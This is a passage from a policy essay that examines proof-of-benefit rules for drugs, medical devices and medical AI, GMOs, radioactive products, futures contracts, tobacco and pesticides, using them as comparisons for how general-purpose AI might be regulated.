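In 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results*, about products that looked promising in mid-stage trials but not in larger, later ones. The later trial failed to confirm efficacy in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. Torcetrapib, one of the seven, greatly raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 of those who did not.

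Early results can mislead even when a trial measures survival itself instead of a surrogate. In a phase 2 trial, women with an aggressive form of breast cancer lived a median of 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 months without it. But the trial had only 123 patients, and the benefit largely vanished in a trial of 519. If companies had been allowed to sell drugs after a promising phase 2 trial, both torcetrapib and iniparib would have reached the market. The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate how often larger trials overturn promising phase 2 results.

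Accelerated approval gives a better idea of what happens when drugs are sold before their benefit is confirmed. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition because it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, and the company must usually run a further trial afterward to confirm it. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. They reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that after more than five years, 20 of the uses, or 43 percent, had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. The other 26 still lacked good evidence of benefit, in some cases because trials were unfinished or had confirmed an effect only on another surrogate.

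*Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) explains why the missing evidence arrives so late. The FDA approved gemtuzumab for a form of leukaemia in May 2000 and let the company design the confirmatory trial, which began in 2004. Researchers stopped the trial because the drug showed no benefit and some patients had died of its toxic effects, and the maker withdrew the drug in 2010. Later trials found that a lower dose did help patients live longer, and the FDA approved that version in 2017, seventeen years after the first approval.

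Withdrawing a drug is also much harder than refusing it. The FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer in 2008, but follow-up studies did not convince it that patients benefited. The manufacturer and many patients disagreed, and at a public hearing patients and their families challenged the agency's right to interfere. The commissioner needed a 69-page decision to end the approval. An official interviewed by Herder called it "Armageddon". In the first 25 years of the accelerated approval programme, companies or the FDA withdrew only 5 of 93 approved cancer uses. After the programme came under scrutiny, another 16 withdrawals followed within about two years, so reluctance to withdraw approvals partly explains the low earlier figure.

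Some surrogates deserve more trust than this. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi give the example of near-copies of complex biological drugs, which laboratory tests can compare with the originals so closely that another trial in patients may add little. They would still require a trial for an Alzheimer's drug with an untried mechanism. The FDA has not always made such distinctions. In March 2026 it approved leucovorin for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and a literature review, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026).

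### Off-label prescribing

In the United States, a drug's first use requires proof of efficacy, but doctors may then prescribe it off-label for other uses on their own judgement. The country still treats these later uses roughly as it treated all drugs before 1962.

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), by David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford, used a 2001 survey of American doctors to estimate how often 160 common drugs were prescribed off-label. It estimated that 21 percent of prescriptions were off-label and that 73 percent of those prescriptions had little or no scientific support, which comes to about 15 of every 100 prescriptions. Some of these uses may have worked, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that a treatment fails.

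A 2016 study by Tewodros Eguale and colleagues looked for side effects in the records of some 46,000 patients in Quebec, whose doctors noted electronically why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it. Patients had side effects 44 percent more often when a drug was prescribed off-label than when it was prescribed for an approved use. The rate was 54 percent higher for off-label uses without strong evidence, but only 10 percent higher for those with it, an increase that could be due to chance. This suggests that evidence protects patients more than approval does. However, off-label patients may already have been sicker, which the researchers could only partly correct for, and the study did not measure whether patients got better.

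The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok draw the opposite lesson in *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, arguing that Congress should drop the efficacy requirement altogether. Doctors learn about new uses for approved drugs from journals, conferences, reference books and colleagues, and in many fields they could hardly practise without those uses. Klein and Tabarrok cite a 1996 study by Howard Beales that found new uses appeared in a standard drug reference an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them. Companies often have no reason to seek approval for an extra use, particularly once the patent has expired. Klein and Tabarrok argue that if society trusts doctors to judge whether a drug works for a second use, it should also trust them to judge the first.

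The 2.5-year lead is good evidence that approval lags behind medical knowledge, but it covers only uses that the FDA eventually accepted. It leaves out uses that doctors adopted and later abandoned, or that still have no support, and Radley's figures suggest there are many of them. CAST is also a warning, because well-informed heart specialists had studied the same literature and reached the same wrong conclusion.

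Requiring proof for a drug's first use but not for off-label uses is also less inconsistent than it looks. By the time a doctor tries a drug off-label, trials for the first use have established a workable dose, revealed the common side effects and shown that the drug has some effect in the body. Without an efficacy rule, doctors would have less of that information about many drugs. One could reasonably argue for a middle course that requires strong proof for only one use, but it would leave most uses of a general-purpose model untested.

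### Dietary supplements

Americans can also buy vitamins, herbs and other supplements that no regulator has found effective. Under a 1994 law that is close to a claims rule, a maker may say that a supplement supports memory or joint health without submitting proof to the FDA. The maker is supposed to have evidence for the statement and may not claim that the supplement treats a disease. The label must say that the FDA has not evaluated the statement.

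Large trials, most of them government-funded, have tested some of the popular products. Researchers gave ginkgo or a placebo to 3,069 people aged 75 or over and followed them for about six years. Dementia developed in 277 of those who took ginkgo and 246 of those who took the placebo. In another trial, of more than 35,000 men, those who took vitamin E had 17 percent more prostate cancer than those who took a placebo. Companies had sold both products for years before these results came out, and both remain on sale.

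Folic acid is the best example on the other side. It sharply reduces the risk of spina bifida and related birth defects. A randomised trial supported this in 1991, and in 1992 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended the vitamin to women of childbearing age. The FDA was slow to accept the evidence. Klein and Tabarrok report that it then threatened to prosecute companies that repeated the recommendation in their advertising. Within a few years the agency was requiring manufacturers to add folic acid to grain products. Women could buy the vitamin throughout, so the harm came from suppressing a true claim.

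In the freer markets of Latin America, drug companies generally made broader claims for their medicines than they did in the United States and gave less information about hazards. Seidman saw little in this conduct to support critics of regulation, who expect companies to protect their reputations by making honest claims.

### How much an efficacy test saves

These cases allow a rough estimate of how much money an efficacy test saves. Peltzman's figures imply that Americans spent about $4 billion a year on prescription drugs. Before the 1962 law, about a fifth of that, or $800 million, went to compounds introduced in the previous five years. If a tenth of that $800 million was wasted, a perfect test would have saved $80 million a year, close to Peltzman's estimate of $100 million. If 31 percent was wasted, which is the share of products that failed the Drug Efficacy Study, the test would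 have saved about $250 million. Peltzman put the law's costs at $350 million to $450 million a year, so preventing wasted spending would not by itself justify the law, even at the higher saving. Both savings estimates assume that bad drugs sold as well as good ones, and neither includes older drugs or combinations.

The harm to health is potentially larger and much harder to estimate. At the rate seen in CAST, giving flecainide or encainide to 100,000 similar patients for ten months would cause about 4,800 extra deaths. Gieringer estimated that delaying every new drug by a year would cause 3,700 to 7,600. A test that prevented one mistake of this size each year could save as many lives as a year's delay would lose, but if such mistakes happen once in twenty years, it would save far fewer. Nobody knows how often they happen, because the deaths are discovered only when someone runs a trial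 that counts them. The number of lives saved also depends on what the test measures, and flecainide and encainide had passed one that counted heartbeats rather than deaths.

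## Evidence from medical devices and medical AI

The 1962 amendments applied to every drug company at once, so economists had to estimate what would have happened without the amendments. Medical devices allow a better comparison, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types of device but not for similar ones. The agency has also let more than a thousand AI products onto the market as medical devices, mostly without evidence that patients do better as a result.

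### Device classes and clearance by resemblance

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency groups devices into types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and assigns each type to one of three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers only have to register with the agency. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as digital mammography machines. Class III covers high-risk devices and new types whose risks nobody yet understands. Makers of Class III devices generally need clinical evidence before approval, much as drug companies do.

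Most Class II devices go through the 510(k) process. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Few makers submit clinical data. The predicate may have reached the market by resembling an older device, and so on back to products sold before 1976. A new device can therefore meet the standard even if nobody ran a trial of any device in the chain.

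The 510(k) route is also much cheaper. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, that put the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for a Class III approval.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, studied what followed when the FDA moved a type of device into a lighter class. The agency moved 12 types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, which let makers use the 510(k) process instead of full approval. In 1996 and 1998 it moved dozens of types from Class II to Class I, which ended the 510(k) requirement for them. Rogers matched each type with two others that had a similar record beforehand and never changed class. The estimated effect is

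(change in the type that moved) − (change in the matched types).

The subtraction removes trends that all devices share, such as the general growth in patenting. Rogers repeated the comparison with devices that treat similar conditions and with devices that the FDA reclassified later. The table gives the results for the matched device types, per type per year. Estimates marked "uncertain" are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

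| Outcome | Average before move from III to II | Effect of move | Average before move from II to I | Effect of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
| Reports of hospitalisation | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reports of life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.7 (uncertain) | 0.07 | −0.7 (uncertain) |
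| Reports of death | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

The move from Class III to Class II raised patent filings by about 140 percent and submissions by about 315 percent. Submissions jumped immediately, partly because companies had products ready or were already selling them in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started new research. A company new to the FDA entered a given device type about once every 14 years before the move and about once every two years afterwards. Submissions from the least experienced companies grew by roughly 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

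Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation but lowered prices. Rogers reports a 32 percent fall in the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices, but the coefficient of −0.32 is for the logarithm of price, which converts to a fall of about 27 percent. That estimate covers 15 device types and relies on a language model to match procedures to devices. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13 percent.

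Rogers did not measure whether the additional devices worked. Later patents were cited more and had a higher market value, which suggests that engineers and investors found them useful, but neither measure shows whether the devices helped patients.

### How much the safety results can bear

Rogers concludes that moving devices from Class III to Class II did not systematically change their safety, but the estimates are less reassuring. Reports of hospitalisation rose by about three per device type per year. The two other comparisons gave increases of nearly the same size, though with only 12 types those could be due to chance. Reports would also have risen if more patients had used the devices, even if the devices were just as safe. Rogers could not correct for changes in use, because only three of the 12 types matched procedures in the insurance records.

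The estimated fall of 1.8 in hospitalisation reports after the move from Class II to Class I also looks odd, because the device types that moved had averaged only 0.14 a year. Their own reports could not have fallen that far, so most of the estimated effect must come from a rise in reports about the matched types.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, identified a possible cause in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study. He notes that the FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals and other facilities in 1991, from distributors in 1993 and from manufacturers in 1996. Many types moved to Class I at about the time manufacturers' reports were added. If manufacturers had more to report about the matched types than about the types that moved, the new reports would look like a safety gain for the types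 that moved. Because there are few earlier reports, it is also hard to tell whether the two groups had been following the same trend.

Rogers addresses this problem in the December 2025 version. Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. Starting about seven years after the move, product recalls, which companies can't easily hide, dropped by about half relative to the matched types. These checks make it unlikely that safety got much worse, but the size of any improvement is uncertain.

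Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other devices. The types that the FDA chose to move out of Class III differ greatly from those it left there. If the types that moved to Class I really resembled their matches, it is unclear why the FDA originally put them in a higher class.

### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the safety gain mainly to the threat of lawsuits. In the 1990s, a company could often defend itself against an injury claim by citing the FDA's clearance of its device. The maker of a Class I device had no clearance to cite, so it faced a greater risk in court and had more reason to prevent injuries. Moving a device from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, which would explain why safety did not improve after those moves.

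If this account is right, large companies should have responded more than small ones, which can escape a ruinous judgment through bankruptcy. Rogers found that serious events fell more among large companies, and that these companies began to mention safety more often in their patents.

In 2015 the FDA ended the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 further device types. Court decisions had already removed the legal defence for most of them, so their makers' exposure to lawsuits hardly changed. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls, and the number of new companies filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

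The 2015 result is good evidence that a regulator can drop a light review of familiar products without causing detectable harm. But the 510(k) process had seldom required proof of benefit, so the result is weak evidence against a proof-of-benefit rule. The move from Class III to Class II is a closer parallel because it ended the general requirement for clinical evidence, but the safety results for that change are the noisiest.

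### Which of these conditions frontier AI meets

All the devices in the study were established types. The FDA relaxed its rules for daily-wear contact lenses after about a decade of collecting evidence from companies' approval applications. For the 1998 moves, it looked for types with well-understood requirements for safe use and no recently reported deaths. It also wanted types that makers were unlikely to turn into something new, and in which a change would be easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk.

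Frontier AI does not meet most of these conditions. Developers replace their models within months, a new model can often do things the previous one could not, and users may not notice when an update makes a model's advice worse. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II no longer makes it less safe once the type is about 30 years old, and that the same is true of a move from Class II to Class I at about 63 years. Those ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results, but general-purpose chatbots are far younger, having reached a wide public only in late 2022.

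The liability condition is partly met. The largest AI developers could pay heavy damages, but many small companies that build products on their models could not. Victims would also have to trace their injury to a model and persuade a court that the developer was responsible. Even where lawsuits work well, they deter harmful products but do little about useless ones. A family whose child learned nothing from an AI tutor might win a refund at most. So liability could replace some safety review but is a poor substitute for proof of benefit.

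The study's strongest lesson for AI is that small companies gained most when requirements became lighter. A start-up selling an AI tutor built on someone else's model probably couldn't afford an approval costing $75 million, though a company that can afford to train a frontier model probably could.

### Cleared AI with little evidence from patients

Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from a planned starting point, and 12 had posted results. Only three had been evaluated in a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

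The maker of software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans can test it on stored scans that radiologists have already read. Showing that it finds about as many bleeds as the predicate, with about as many false alarms, may be enough for clearance. But patients may not benefit, because radiologists might ignore the alerts or might already read urgent scans so quickly that an alert saves no time. Accuracy is a surrogate endpoint here, as the suppression of irregular heartbeats was in the CAST trial.

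Lunde's count may be somewhat low, because a hospital can register a trial without naming the product it uses. But even if the search missed nine of every ten studies of patient outcomes, the true figure would be about 30 devices, or 2 percent. Some devices do not need a trial that counts deaths. If software only measures heart volume faster than a technician can, a study of its accuracy and speed may be enough.

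Lunde names several causes, including the reliance on predicates, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals and the lack of financial reward for producing evidence. The consequences extend beyond the United States because other countries often accept FDA clearance as sufficient. Some of these countries are poorer, and their patients and hospitals differ from those in the original tests.

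### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Most of these devices perform one narrow task. A product built on a language model can receive almost any question and give many answers, which makes it harder to compare with a predicate. Few such products have been through review. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. At least one product, UpDoc, is a partial exception. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that UpDoc converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

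On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Under the approach it describes, each function would be rated by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" to the chest pain advice would not lower its rank.

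The FDA compares its suggested approach to the training and assessment of doctors. Nobody tests a doctor on every case that might come up, and nobody can test a chatbot on every possible conversation. A company would first run the product through a large set of benchmark tests, covering such things as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

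1. running the product on records of past patients;
2. running it alongside real care, with its answers hidden from staff;
3. having trained actors consult it;
4. asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases;
5. following patients in a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The paper says that not every product would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, it suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This would be more demanding than a comparison with an older device, and it resembles a comparative rule. But it would still test the quality of the advice rather than the benefit to patients, which also depends on whether they understand and follow it.

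According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not appear to want a separate standard of evidence for these devices, and its paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The company selling the finished device would have to evaluate it, while the developer of the underlying model could voluntarily give the FDA information in confidence. The agency would therefore assess a medical use of a general-purpose model without assessing the model itself. The developer may update the model after the device is cleared, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to such changes.

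The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial before release tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Unlike a trial before release, monitoring can catch a decline after an update. However, monitoring cannot easily show benefit, because doctors who review a sample of the product's answers do not see what would have happened to the same patients without it. Drug companies have also made slow progress with studies they promised to run after approval, which is another reason for caution.

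Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating products by independence and potential harm. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment.

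### A pilot that collects the evidence during use

The FDA is already trying a version of this exchange in its TEMPO pilot, which covers digital devices for certain chronic conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain, depression and anxiety. The agency agrees not to enforce some requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while the devices are used under ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for measured improvements in patients' health. It plans to admit up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

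According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, a device must not pose a potentially serious risk, and the company should supply data supporting "a reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". The company also proposes performance goals, a plan for analysing patients' outcomes and a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months. The FDA expects the company to use the data it collects to apply for ordinary authorisation eventually. The pilot requires evidence of safety and a plausible case for benefit at the start, and leaves proof of benefit until later.

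The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names Dexcom as the first participant, with a programme that gives people glucose readings and AI-generated insights. According to the page, the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses. By 21 August three more companies had joined, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device Past FDA* reports that Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, but that the other three companies have published little about their study designs.

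The pilot will be a good test of benefit only if it has comparison groups, which the FDA's list of suggested information does not mention. Many people with depression improve over a few months whatever treatment they receive, so Limbic's results will be weak evidence of benefit without a comparison group. The FDA and Medicare could create one by offering the service to randomly chosen patients a few months before the others. The pilot's terms also leave the timetable for seeking authorisation to be discussed with each company, so a product with weak results could stay in use for some time.

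### Germany's year to prove a benefit

Germany has run a larger scheme of this kind since 2020, with a firmer deadline. Doctors can prescribe health apps listed in a national register, and the statutory health insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices decides on each application within three months. Makers can get a permanent listing if they already have a suitable comparative study, or a provisional one for a year if they don't but can present promising early data and a study plan from an independent institution.

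During that year, insurers pay for the app while the maker runs its study. The maker has to show a "positive effect on care". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how care works for patients, such as helping them keep to their treatment. The institute can extend the trial period by up to a year. If the maker still has no proof, the app loses its listing.

By the end of September 2023, the register had admitted 55 apps and removed six, according to the national association of statutory health insurers. Roughly half of the remaining 49 had permanent listings, and the others were provisional. Among apps with a final outcome, about one in five had been removed. The rate among all admitted apps was lower, at 11 percent, because it includes the provisional apps. Some makers withdrew for commercial reasons, so not every removal was a failed trial.

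Makers set their own prices for the first year, within limits, and then negotiate with insurers. Insurers object to paying the highest prices before they have good evidence on whether an app works, and a maker whose study fails generally keeps what it has earned. But the deadline gives makers a strong reason to finish their studies, which drug companies often lack after accelerated approval. It also lets the regulator remove a product without having to prove that it is useless.

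An app needs a European safety mark before it can apply to the register, and it can stay on sale after losing its listing. Germany therefore makes proof of benefit a condition of insurance coverage, but patients can still buy an unproven app themselves.

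## Other laws that demand proof of benefit

Legislatures have also required proof of benefit for genetically modified crops, radioactive consumer products, futures contracts and e-cigarettes. Most of these laws consider a product's benefit to society as well as to its buyer, so they are closer than drug law to a test of social benefit.

### Norway's test for genetically modified organisms

Section 10 of the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) lets the government approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk to health or the environment. Officials must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development. The applicant supplies an impact assessment, an advisory board comments on it, and the Environment Agency makes a recommendation. A product already approved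 elsewhere in the European Economic Area needs no approval under the act, but the government can ban it if it conflicts with the act's purposes, which include ethics and social acceptability.

Bioteknologirådet, the advisory board, reviewed the act's first 33 years in *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026) and found only one case that these criteria had decided by themselves. It concerned maize 1507, which resists insects and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium. In its *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017), the Ministry of Climate and Environment accepted that importing the maize for animal feed and industry would not increase risks in Norway. But Norway had taken the weedkiller off its own market in 2008, and the ministry thought it wrong to import a crop that exposed people elsewhere to it. The ministry called the ethical objections sufficient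 on their own, and added that the maize had no traits of special use to Norwegians and no known customers in Norway.

The Environment Agency had applied the same criteria and recommended allowing the maize, while 15 of the advisory board's 19 members had wanted a ban. When the ministry banned the maize, it also banned three lines of oilseed rape, mainly because spilled seeds might spread, and allowed five carnations with altered petal colours. Carnations remain the only genetically modified products approved for sale under the act. A new colour of cut flower seems unlikely to benefit society more than animal feed. The ministry seems to have used the criteria to stop a product it found objectionable rather than to demand evidence of benefit from every product.

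One ban in 33 years may understate the law's effect, because companies hardly ever applied. The European Union has approved about 100 genetically modified products for food and feed. Norway has approved one, an oil for fish feed, which was exempt from the benefit test because it is a processed product. Bioteknologirådet thinks the extra requirements may have made Norway less attractive to companies, but it does not attribute the whole difference to the benefit test, since Norway also has its own approval procedure and companies make their own judgements about the market.

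The board also found that the test produced little evidence. Applicants had to answer general questions, mostly about harm, and their answers were hard to document, so the board often lacked the information to judge benefit at all. A large benefit has also never counted in a product's favour. Norway has almost no room to approve products the EU has forbidden, though it can ban ones the EU has approved.

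The Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology unanimously supported keeping the criteria in its official review, *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023). It proposed merging them into a single ethical assessment and exempting field trials. Parliament's exemption for field trials took effect in October 2025, and about five months later Norway approved its first field trial under the act, of a blight-resistant potato. In June 2026, 10 of the advisory board's 15 members called for abolishing the criteria. The other five wanted to keep them as a means of democratic control and to support consumers' trust.

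### Radiation: a toaster and a gas meter

Radiation law assumes that any exposure may do some harm, so a use with no benefit does not justify even a tiny dose. In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* forbid anyone from starting a new type of activity involving radiation until the government has found it justified. The applicant makes the case, and a minister weighs the economic, social and other benefits against the harm to health.

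European law banned adding radioactive substances to toys, personal ornaments, cosmetics and food, regardless of any benefit the maker claimed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise treats frivolous uses of such substances in consumer products as unjustified. In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy statement makes approval of a consumer product containing radioactive material depend on people's exposure and on the product's "apparent usefulness".

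In 2005 a British inventor sought approval for a toaster with a built-in smoke detector that would stop it before the bread burned. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Consultation Report on the Safety Toaster Application for Justification* (2005) lists the claimed benefits, including perfect toast, fewer kitchen fires and fewer false alarms in hospitals. The inventor also claimed that people would eat less carcinogenic burnt toast, but the Food Standards Agency called this misleading. Fire officials agreed that toasters were a major cause of false alarms, but nobody produced national figures. The government's radiation experts thought the toaster's purpose and benefits were very different from those of an ordinary smoke detector, and Northern Ireland's environment department opposed the application.

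The toaster passed anyway because the law judges types of activity, not individual products, as the Department of Trade and Industry's *Statement by the Justifying Authority on its proposed Justification Determination* (2005) explains. A smoke detector uses radiation the same way in a toaster as on a ceiling, and ceiling detectors were already an accepted practice. The inventor therefore didn't have to prove that the toaster itself was beneficial, although the toaster still had to pass safety tests before going on sale.

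Seven years later the company Sentec applied to use the same radioactive source, americium-241, to measure the flow of gas in household meters. This time the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Determination on an application for the use of a sealed radioactive source* (2012) classed the use as new, so the meter had to face the full test, which it failed. According to the department's *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013), Sentec put no figures on the benefits of its design. It cited the government's estimates for smart meters in general, but most of those benefits come from sending data to the supplier and would arise with any accurate sensor. Officials accepted that the design might cut costs but wanted better evidence of how much.

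The minister refused mainly because of doubts about safety. Mercury in the gas supply might corrode the source over 20 years and cause an unnoticed leak. Sentec had a theoretical study suggesting that the risk was low, but no physical tests in gas. With about 23 million gas meters due for replacement and only a vague case for the product's benefits, the minister could not be confident that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

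The toaster's benefits were no better documented than the meter's, so whether each product was judged new mattered more than the evidence of its benefit. Medical devices avoid scrutiny in the same way when they are cleared because they resemble older ones. An AI developer would have a strong reason to describe each release as a minor variation on the last.

Few applicants have faced this test. The *Justification Application Centre Register* had numbered only 23 applications by November 2015. The government has found Rolls-Royce's small reactor design justified, subject to Parliament's approval, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR*. But the test may soon become a formality for nuclear power. An official review has recommended that planning permission, a site licence or the second stage of the regulators' design assessment should automatically count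 as justification, according to Burges Salmon's *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, a law firm's summary. The government has accepted all of the review's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. A reactor could then meet the benefit requirement by getting partway through an assessment of safety, security and environmental impact.

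### Futures contracts and the economic purpose test

A futures contract fixes a price today for a sale at a later date. A wheat farmer can use one to guard against a fall in prices, and a speculator can use the same contract to bet on prices. From the mid-1970s, an American exchange that wanted to list a new contract had to show the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that it served an economic purpose. In practice, the exchange had to show that businesses could be expected to use the contract more than occasionally to reduce their risks or to set prices in their own deals.

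The commission seldom refused a contract outright. Exchanges could nearly always describe some business that might use the contract, and the commission judged that description before trading began. Most new contracts of the period failed to attract lasting trade, so approval did not reliably show that businesses wanted them. The test probably still discouraged exchanges from proposing contracts that were plainly bets. Congress dropped the test in 2000, and an exchange can now certify for itself that a new contract complies with the law and list it the next business day.

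The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed a tougher version after the financial crisis, in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). Before a financial product could be sold, a new agency would have to find that people were likely to use it more for insurance than for gambling. Posner and Weyl based this test on how each use affects risk. When a farmer sells wheat futures to a baker as insurance, both can end up with less risk. When two people who have no stake in wheat but disagree about its price trade the same futures, they are gambling. One gains what the other loses, and both take on unnecessary risk.

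The main difficulty is that hedging and speculation depend on each other. A farmer who wants to sell on a particular morning may find no baker who wants to buy, so a speculator buys instead. Posner and Weyl therefore judge a product by the overall balance of its uses, which the agency would have to estimate in advance. A general-purpose AI model raises the same problem because it also combines good and bad uses in one product, but a contract on wheat prices has far fewer uses to predict.

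Congress has not adopted the proposal, but in 2010 it gave the commission power to block contracts on certain events, such as wars and gaming, if they are contrary to the public interest. The commission used this power in 2023 to stop the exchange Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. It argued, among other things, that few businesses could use them to hedge. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2024 because the law did not cover elections, and did not decide whether the contracts had a benefit.

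### Tobacco products and the health of the whole population

The 2009 American law on new tobacco products is the clearest working example of a social rule. A company must show the FDA that selling its product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency considers the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. It must consider whether the product will make existing users more likely to quit and other people more likely to start.

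For e-cigarettes, this means weighing smokers who switch to something less harmful against teenagers who take up nicotine. The FDA has been especially demanding about sweet and fruit flavours, which attract the young, and expects good evidence that they help adult smokers more than tobacco flavour does. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 smokers switch when offered the tobacco flavour and 110 switch when offered mango. The FDA credits the mango version with only the extra 10, and the benefit to them has to outweigh the harm to the additional teenagers it attracts.

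Companies applied to sell millions of e-cigarette products by a deadline in September 2020. Within a year the FDA had refused more than 900,000 flavoured ones, generally because the applications had no randomised trial, long-term study of users or similarly strong evidence that the flavours helped smokers. By July 2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products. In January 2025 it also authorised 20 Zyn nicotine pouch products, citing evidence that a substantial share of smokers and users of other oral tobacco had switched to them completely.

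Some of the refused companies sued, complaining that the FDA had told them long-term studies would probably be unnecessary and then faulted them for not having any. The Supreme Court largely sided with the agency in 2025. The companies' complaint still illustrates how a regulator applying a broad standard may work out what evidence it wants only after the applications arrive.

This test has produced far more refusals than Norway's, and for reasons a company could address. The FDA can name the outcomes that matter, smokers switching to the product and non-users starting to use it, and researchers know how to measure both. Norway's officials had to judge benefit to society with no agreed measure. A regulator of general-purpose AI models would be closer to the position of Norway's officials, unless it assessed one use at a time.

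The tobacco law also shows how an exemption can weaken a good test. Products already on the market in February 2007 never had to pass the test, and a new cigarette can avoid it if it is substantially equivalent to an older one. Ordinary cigarettes, the most harmful products in the category, therefore stayed on sale while the FDA refused products that were probably less dangerous. Shops also kept selling unauthorised e-cigarettes in large numbers, so a refusal often failed to remove the product from sale.

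### Pesticides: leaving efficacy to the buyer

American pesticide regulation has moved away from requiring proof of benefit before sale. The Environmental Protection Agency used to review evidence that a pesticide worked before registering it. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to waive that requirement, and it soon did so for most products. Manufacturers must still make sure their products work, and the agency can ask to see their data. It continues to review safety, but it doesn't normally check the efficacy data before sale.

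The reasoning was that a farmer can see whether the weeds have died and will not buy a useless product twice. Universities and state advisers also run field trials and publish the results. The agency kept its efficacy requirement for products that protect public health, such as disinfectants and treatments for rats, ticks and mosquitoes. A hospital cleaner can't see whether a disinfectant has killed the bacteria on a table, and patients may die if it hasn't.

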